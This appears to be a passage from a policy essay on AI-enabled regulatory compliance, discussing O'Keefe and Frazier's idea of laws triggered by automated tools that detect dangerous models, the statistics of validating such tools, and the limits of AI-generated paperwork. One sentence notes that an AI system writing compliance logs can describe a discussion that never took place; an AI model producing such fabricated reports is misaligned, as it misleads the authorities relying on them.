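Detailed oversight is expensive, which is one reason to use crude cutoffs. O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, argue that AI itself will make compliance much cheaper. They expect AI systems to test other models for dangerous abilities, look for security flaws, track changes in the law, train staff, file reports and answer regulators' questions. Some burdens would remain, since AI can't stand guard at a data centre or shorten a months-long waiting period required by law.

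They suggest that a law could take effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. In their example, a law restricts the export of models that would greatly help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated tool can identify such models for no more than $10,000 each. The tool must wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless models and miss at most 1% of dangerous ones.

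A tool like that would make careful judgement practical. Suppose 1,000 models are large enough for the law to apply and ten of them are dangerous. The tool would flag about ten dangerous models and ten harmless ones. Experts could then spend weeks on each of those 20 models, which they could not do for all 1,000.

It would be hard to show that the tool is this good. To be 95% confident that it met the limit, the Secretary would need it to catch every dangerous model in a trial of about 300 that everyone agreed were dangerous. A tool that misses 1% of dangerous models would still pass that trial about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Nobody has 300 such models, and Anthropic's long laboratory trial could not settle whether its own model was dangerous. An official under pressure to decide would probably test the tool against something easier, such as scores on a biology benchmark, and the law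 would then rest on that measure. If the official refused, the law might never take effect. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous abilities could arrive before the tools that trigger the law.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that companies which properly use an approved compliance tool could face fewer inspections, or that courts could presume they had obeyed the law. This would write into statute the deference that Krieger and colleagues found in judges' opinions. Companies that mislead the tool would lose the protection, and regulators would first have to make sure that the tool actually improves safety. The second condition is the important one, and judges often didn't ask whether employers' policies worked.

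Faster paperwork does not by itself improve the work it describes. The teacher with a bonus for test results lost three hours of spelling practice a week to logging her discussions about stories. If AI wrote the log, she would get those hours back, but the value of her teaching would rise only from 2.4 to 3, because she would still spend only one hour on stories. The authority would also learn even less from the log than before, since an AI system can describe a good discussion that never took place.

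The effort of preparing documents has also limited how many governments ask for. The average American environmental impact statement took 1,675 days, according to a 2014 government report that O'Keefe and Frazier cite. That delay is a strong argument against requiring more statements, but the argument would be weaker if each one took an afternoon. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine companies' AI systems commenting on proposed rules and regulators' AI systems analysing the comments, which would let regulators consider many more versions of a rule. It could also produce long exchanges that nobody who knows the company reads.

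AI seems more likely to help where it collects evidence that previously took people too much work to collect. *Null Compliance* needed 155 investigators to check 391 employers, whereas an AI system could check the website of every large employer in New York each week. It could also send a hiring tool thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which would reveal some kinds of bias that an impact ratio misses. But if an employer had posted nothing, the city would still have to demand its records to find out whether it was using a covered tool.
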